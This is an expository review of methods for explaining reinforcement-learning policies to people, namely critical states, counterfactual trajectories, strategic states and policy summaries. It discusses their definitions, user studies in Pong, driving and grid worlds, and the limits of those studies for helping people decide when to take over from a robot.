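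The method works only if the person and the network treat the same states as similar. Huang measures the similarity of two states by the distance between the network's internal representations of them, and assumes, without testing it, that people generalise in the same way. A passenger probably groups scenes by where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. A network that works from camera images might also respond to low sun or a wet road, and then a merge that the passenger saw at noon could mislead them about what the car will do in the same merge at dusk.

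## Showing where a black-box policy's choices matter

People don't need to know what a policy does in every state if most of its choices make little difference. A car on an empty highway can speed up slightly, slow down slightly or drift a little to one side without changing the journey much. But if a car in front slams on its brakes, the car behind must slow down at once. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang and colleagues call a state *critical* if it matters a lot which action the robot takes there. They propose showing people what the policy does only in its critical states.

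Huang's thesis suggests also telling people that only these states and similar ones are critical, so they can infer that the policy has no strong preference elsewhere. If only 20 of a robot's 1,000 states are critical, 20 examples cover every choice that matters, even if the policy follows no pattern. People still can't predict what the robot will do in the other 980 states, where its choice matters little.

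In one version of the thesis's two-goal grid world, the robot can move only up or right and can't cross grey squares. The policy's only critical state is the square where moving up keeps the 10-point goal within reach, while moving right commits the robot to the 1-point goal.

### Two ways to find critical states

The first definition uses *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

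H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A state is critical if the entropy H(s) is below a chosen threshold. For a car with four possible actions, entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. If the car brakes 97% of the time and takes each of the other actions 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this definition useless. A policy trained only to maximise reward may always choose an action worth 10 points over one worth 9.99. Its entropy is then zero even where the choice hardly matters, and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore use *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which trains the policy to maximise the expected value of

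Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t + α × entropy at step t),

where γ discounts later steps and α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The policy learns to act randomly where its choice makes little difference and purposefully where a lot of reward is at stake. For a single choice with α = 1, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its value. It picks an action worth 10 over one worth 9.99 only about half the time, but picks it over one worth 2 in 99.97% of cases.

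The second definition uses these values directly. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. A state is critical if

(highest Q) − (average Q over all actions)

is above a threshold. This difference is how much the robot would lose on average by choosing an action at random.

The two definitions can give different results. The table compares them in three made-up situations, using the action probabilities that maximum-entropy training would produce for a single choice with α = 1.

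| Situation | Values of the four actions | Highest minus average | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10, 10, 9.9, 9.9 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.01 |
| Barrier close on the left | 10, 10, 10, −30 | 10 | 1.58 |

Next to the barrier, three actions are equally good and the fourth causes a crash. The value-based definition ranks this as the most critical of the three situations. The entropy-based definition ranks it closer to the empty road, because the policy is undecided among the three good actions. The value-based definition does better here, because a passenger would presumably want to know that the car won't steer into the barrier.

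Huang and colleagues also found it more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to look random without behaving randomly. They give the example of a simulator that cuts off actions beyond a limit. A driving policy could then spread its probability over many steering commands that all turn the wheel as far as it will go. The policy's entropy would be high even though the car always turned sharply.

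Neither definition requires knowing the policy's true reward weights, or even that such weights exist. The first needs only the action probabilities, while the second needs action values, which some training methods learn alongside the policy from the training reward. Engineers who trained a car to copy human drivers might have only the probabilities, and these could mislead them. If nearly all the recorded drivers kept straight on an empty road, the policy would have low entropy there, even though a small drift would do no harm.

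### From 10,000 steps to ten examples

A policy may have thousands of critical states, many of them almost identical. To choose a few for people to see, Huang and colleagues do the following:

1. They run the policy for 10,000 time steps and record the states it encounters.
2. They rank these states by how far the highest action value exceeds the average, and keep the top 10%.
3. They sort the remaining 1,000 states into ten clusters, so that similar states end up together.
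4. They show people what the policy does in the most critical state from each cluster.

Clustering keeps people from seeing the same near-collision ten times, much as coverage made sure they saw every driving strategy. Huang and colleagues judge similarity by the output of the network's last hidden layer, so clustering requires access to the network's internals, although the definitions of a critical state do not. Engineers without that access could instead cluster states by the cars' positions and speeds.

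Taking the top 10% instead of applying a fixed threshold has a drawback. Even a policy that has barely learned to tell good actions from bad ones will yield ten "critical" states, while a policy with 20 distinct kinds of critical state could show only ten. In either case, people can't be sure that the policy has no strong preference in a situation missing from the examples.

### What a person can do with the examples

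Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose critical states include stopping at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crossing, and at an empty crossing. One potential passenger sees that stopping at an empty crossing makes no sense and refuses to ride. Another is willing to ride but notices that none of the examples shows a pedestrian crossing elsewhere on the road, so will be ready to take over if that happens.

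Both passengers are comparing the policy's critical states with their own idea of when a choice matters. The comparison can turn out in four ways:

| Critical in the person's view? | Critical for the policy? | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and the action is right | Leave the policy in control |
| Yes | Yes, but the action is wrong | Decline to use the policy, or take over |
| Yes | No (*false negative*) | Decline to use the policy, or take over |
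| No | Yes (*false positive*) | Question whether the policy has learned the task |

This approach can handle the merging policy with contradictory trade-offs, because people can see both merges without having to find one set of weights that explains them. But it gives them no rule for predicting what the car will do at a junction unlike either scene.

### How people react to mistakes: Pong

Huang and colleagues first studied how people respond when critical states show a flaw in a policy. They used Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles to hit a ball back and forth. A paddle's movement matters when the ball is about to reach it, but hardly matters while the ball is travelling away.

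The researchers divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw a set of critical states assembled by hand. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included a state that shouldn't have been there, and one showed a wrong action. The sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set of critical states. They were also less willing to use it and more likely to think it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for each). A missing or spurious critical state did not significantly lower any of these ratings.

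The researchers then asked whether people would take over from the policy in six situations. Before seeing anything about the policy, people had agreed that only two were critical, and they mostly chose to take over in those two. The groups that had seen missing or spurious states tended to take over more often there than the group with the correct set, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Almost half of the group with the correct set still chose to take over, even though they had seen the policy act correctly in similar situations.

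The weak response to missing states is a problem because the method relies on people noticing what the examples leave out. The policy with the missing state would probably fail to hit balls coming from above, but people rated it about as highly as the correct one. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is so simple, people assumed the policy could handle situations they hadn't seen. The study also had only about 12 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a missing state is probably harder to notice on a busy road than in Pong.

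### Telling a better policy from a worse one: driving

The main study used two neural networks that steered a car along a simulated highway, passing slower traffic. On average, the one trained for 10,000 iterations crashed once every 700 time steps, and the one trained for 3,000 crashed once every 640. Many crashes were unavoidable because the networks could steer but not brake. The crash rates differed by less than 10%, but the worse network failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle.

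Sixty people, split into three groups, learned about both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw randomly chosen states, and the third watched each policy drive for a minute. The random states and the minute of driving represented what people would see by being around the car.

People then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take over in nine traffic situations, seven of which were critical. Across those seven, people who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether the gap between the policies depended on what people had seen, and it did (p = 0.005).

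Stated opinions were less clear. People who had seen the critical states rated the better policy more favourably on all five questions about trust and ability, but the only significant difference was in whether they agreed with what the robot treated as crucial (p = 0.01). The differences in trust and in willingness to use the policies were not significant.

The result for taking over is the best evidence for critical states, but the reported test probably makes it look stronger than it is. Judging by its numbers, the test appears to treat the 840 answers as separate, although they came from 60 people who each rated two policies in seven situations. Someone who generally disliked one policy would give it high ratings for taking over in all seven, and the test would largely count these as seven pieces of evidence. The study also compared only one pair of policies, so its result may depend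 on how revealing their critical states were. Two of the examples for the worse policy were visibly false positives.

The combined ratings also don't show whether people knew *where* the worse policy would fail. Overall, people who had seen critical states were less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. The worse policy failed in at least two of the seven situations, where being more reluctant to take over would be dangerous. Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states increase trust and make it more appropriate. The claim that trust became more appropriate holds for the comparison between the policies, but a safety driver also needs to take over in the right places.

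### What the person has to supply

People can compare a policy's critical states with their own only if they already understand the task. Huang and colleagues think it is fair to assume that someone supervising a car or a factory robot does, but perhaps not someone supervising more complex work. A passenger can see that stopping at an empty crossing is odd, but most people couldn't say which of a surgical robot's movements are critical.

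People also have to generalise from ten examples to all the states that the policy treats the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest modelling how people do this and then showing extra states, critical or not, to correct their misunderstandings. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) takes a step in this direction for people who can take over from an agent. It describes judging each candidate collection of examples by training a separate set of networks on it and checking how well they capture the agent's behaviour in situations outside the collection. Because the networks are only stand-ins for human learners, the examples still need testing on people.

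Engineers could also tell people directly how a robot tends to fail. Participants in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) decided whether they wanted a robot arm to do a task in their home. In one example, they read that the robot's estimated success rate for pouring corn into a pan was 80%, that it might spill the corn on the floor, and that it had succeeded in three of five attempts at a similar task. Such a warning doesn't depend on anyone noticing a gap, but engineers can warn only about failures they know about or can foresee.

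Critical states show where a policy strongly favours some actions over others, but not why. A passenger who sees a car swerve away from a lorry in one example can't tell whether it would also swerve away from a van, or whether it was reacting to the lorry's size, the lorry's speed or a shadow on the road. If the policy had a reward function with known features, that would settle these questions.

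Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to show people what a policy is heading towards. Their method groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then picks out *strategic states* that lie on many of the policy's routes out of each group. In a grid world with four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the strategic states are the doors. They argue that the policy isn't necessarily heading towards the states where its choice matters.

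Luss and colleagues tested the method with a small version of Pac-Man, using one policy trained to eat food and another trained to hunt the ghost. Across 32 usable responses, participants identified the right policy more often from strategic states than from a visual display of decision rules (p = 0.01). They found fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule displays. However, participants only had to choose between two objectives they knew in advance, which is much easier than predicting the next move. The study also didn't compare strategic states with critical states.

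### Situations the policy doesn't normally meet

All the critical states in the driving study came from 10,000 steps of the policy's own driving. If the car never drifted half out of its lane during those steps, no example could show what the policy does from there. Yet a trained network is most likely to behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations like this.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, use a second policy to reach them:

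1. They run the original policy in its training environment and pause it at a random point.
2. An *exploratory policy* takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the robot somewhere it wouldn't normally go.
3. The original policy takes control again and continues from there.
4. People watch a video of what it does.

The new starting points are called *counterfactual states* because the video shows what the policy would do if it started there. The exploratory policy reaches these states through ordinary actions, so they are all at least reachable. If an engineer placed the robot in random states instead, many of them might be impossible to reach in practice.

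The method works best when the robot will face new starting points in a world that otherwise works the same way. Videos of a car on dry roads would teach a viewer little about how it drives when every road is icy. If there are only a few patches of ice, the videos could still help by showing what the car does once it has slid into an unusual position, though they wouldn't show the skid itself.

Frost and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four connected rooms. They trained a policy to reach a goal from one room, then tested whether people could predict its behaviour when it started in another room, where it usually failed. Each person saw ten examples, which were either random, critical or counterfactual, and then answered ten questions by picking the policy's real behaviour from three videos. One wrong video showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a visibly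 different kind of failure.

| Examples shown | Picked the right video (10 people per group) | Predicted success or failure correctly (17 to 21 people per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

Participants who saw counterfactual examples did significantly better on the first task than the other groups, but guessing would have scored 33%. The other groups scored far below that, so the improvement came from not misleading people. Those groups had never seen the policy in the room where the test began, and Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed a policy that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Participants who assumed this probably chose the video in which the policy succeeded.

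In the second task, people predicted whether a policy would reach the goal from a given state, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Each of the two policies could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions were spread evenly across the rooms, someone who always predicted failure would have scored about 75%, more than any group did.

This is a harsh test of critical states, because none of them came from the room where people had to make predictions. It shows that choosing the most critical moments isn't enough if the examples leave out the situations that people will have to judge. The two approaches could be combined by using an exploratory policy to find unfamiliar situations and a measure of criticality to choose which of them to show. Frost and colleagues suggest this combination but picked their counterfactual examples at random. They also wrote the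 exploratory policy by hand, which is feasible in a grid world but would be much harder in traffic.

*Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a journal article by members of both teams, presents the two methods as complementary. It concludes that critical states help people understand a policy faster when there are many possible states, and that counterfactual states, which the robot doesn't visit naturally, work better when its environment changes. The grid-world results support the second conclusion only in that counterfactual states worked better than other examples. People who saw them could still barely pick out the policy's behaviour.

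### Do newer summaries improve prediction?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies critical states as a form of *policy summary*, a small selection of states or sequences that shows people broadly how an agent behaves. A well-known example is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. It also looks for states where the choice of action matters, but shows people short videos and filters out sequences that are too similar.

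Researchers have often judged such summaries by asking people how confident they feel or how well they think they understand the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that these ratings reveal people's opinions but not whether an explanation is useful. It calls for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent or working with it. The driving study shows why this matters, since its clearest result was in when people would take over, not in how much they said they trusted each policy.

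A similar split appeared in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which summarised how several agents divide up a task. Twenty people used both a new kind of summary and a separate flowchart for each agent. They answered questions about how the agents coordinate better with the new summary, but showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings. The result is encouraging for policy summaries, although answering questions about coordination differs from predicting an action in a new situation.

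*From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos and measures opinion and performance separately. People first say which summary they find more helpful, then try to match a summary to the right agent from videos of three agents. The matching task tests whether a summary helps people tell agents apart, which they might do from a single obvious habit without being able to predict much else about the agent's behaviour.

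The user study in *CausalXRL* (2026) tests whether people can predict an agent's behaviour, which is closer to what a passenger has to do. Participants see a position in a strategy game and choose which of several plans the agent will follow, such as building a barracks and then training a particular type of soldier. One group can look back at earlier positions, while the other sees a model of the causes behind the agent's decisions. A similar test with driving policies could compare critical states with an equal number of ordinary scenes and count how often people correctly predict what the car will do next.

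Any summary of a neural policy also goes out of date when engineers retrain the network. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compares ways of demonstrating the change to people, who give feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judge updated versions of its policy. For a car, the useful examples after an update would be critical states where the new policy acts differently from the old one. Without them, a passenger who had learned to rely on the old behaviour could take over too late.
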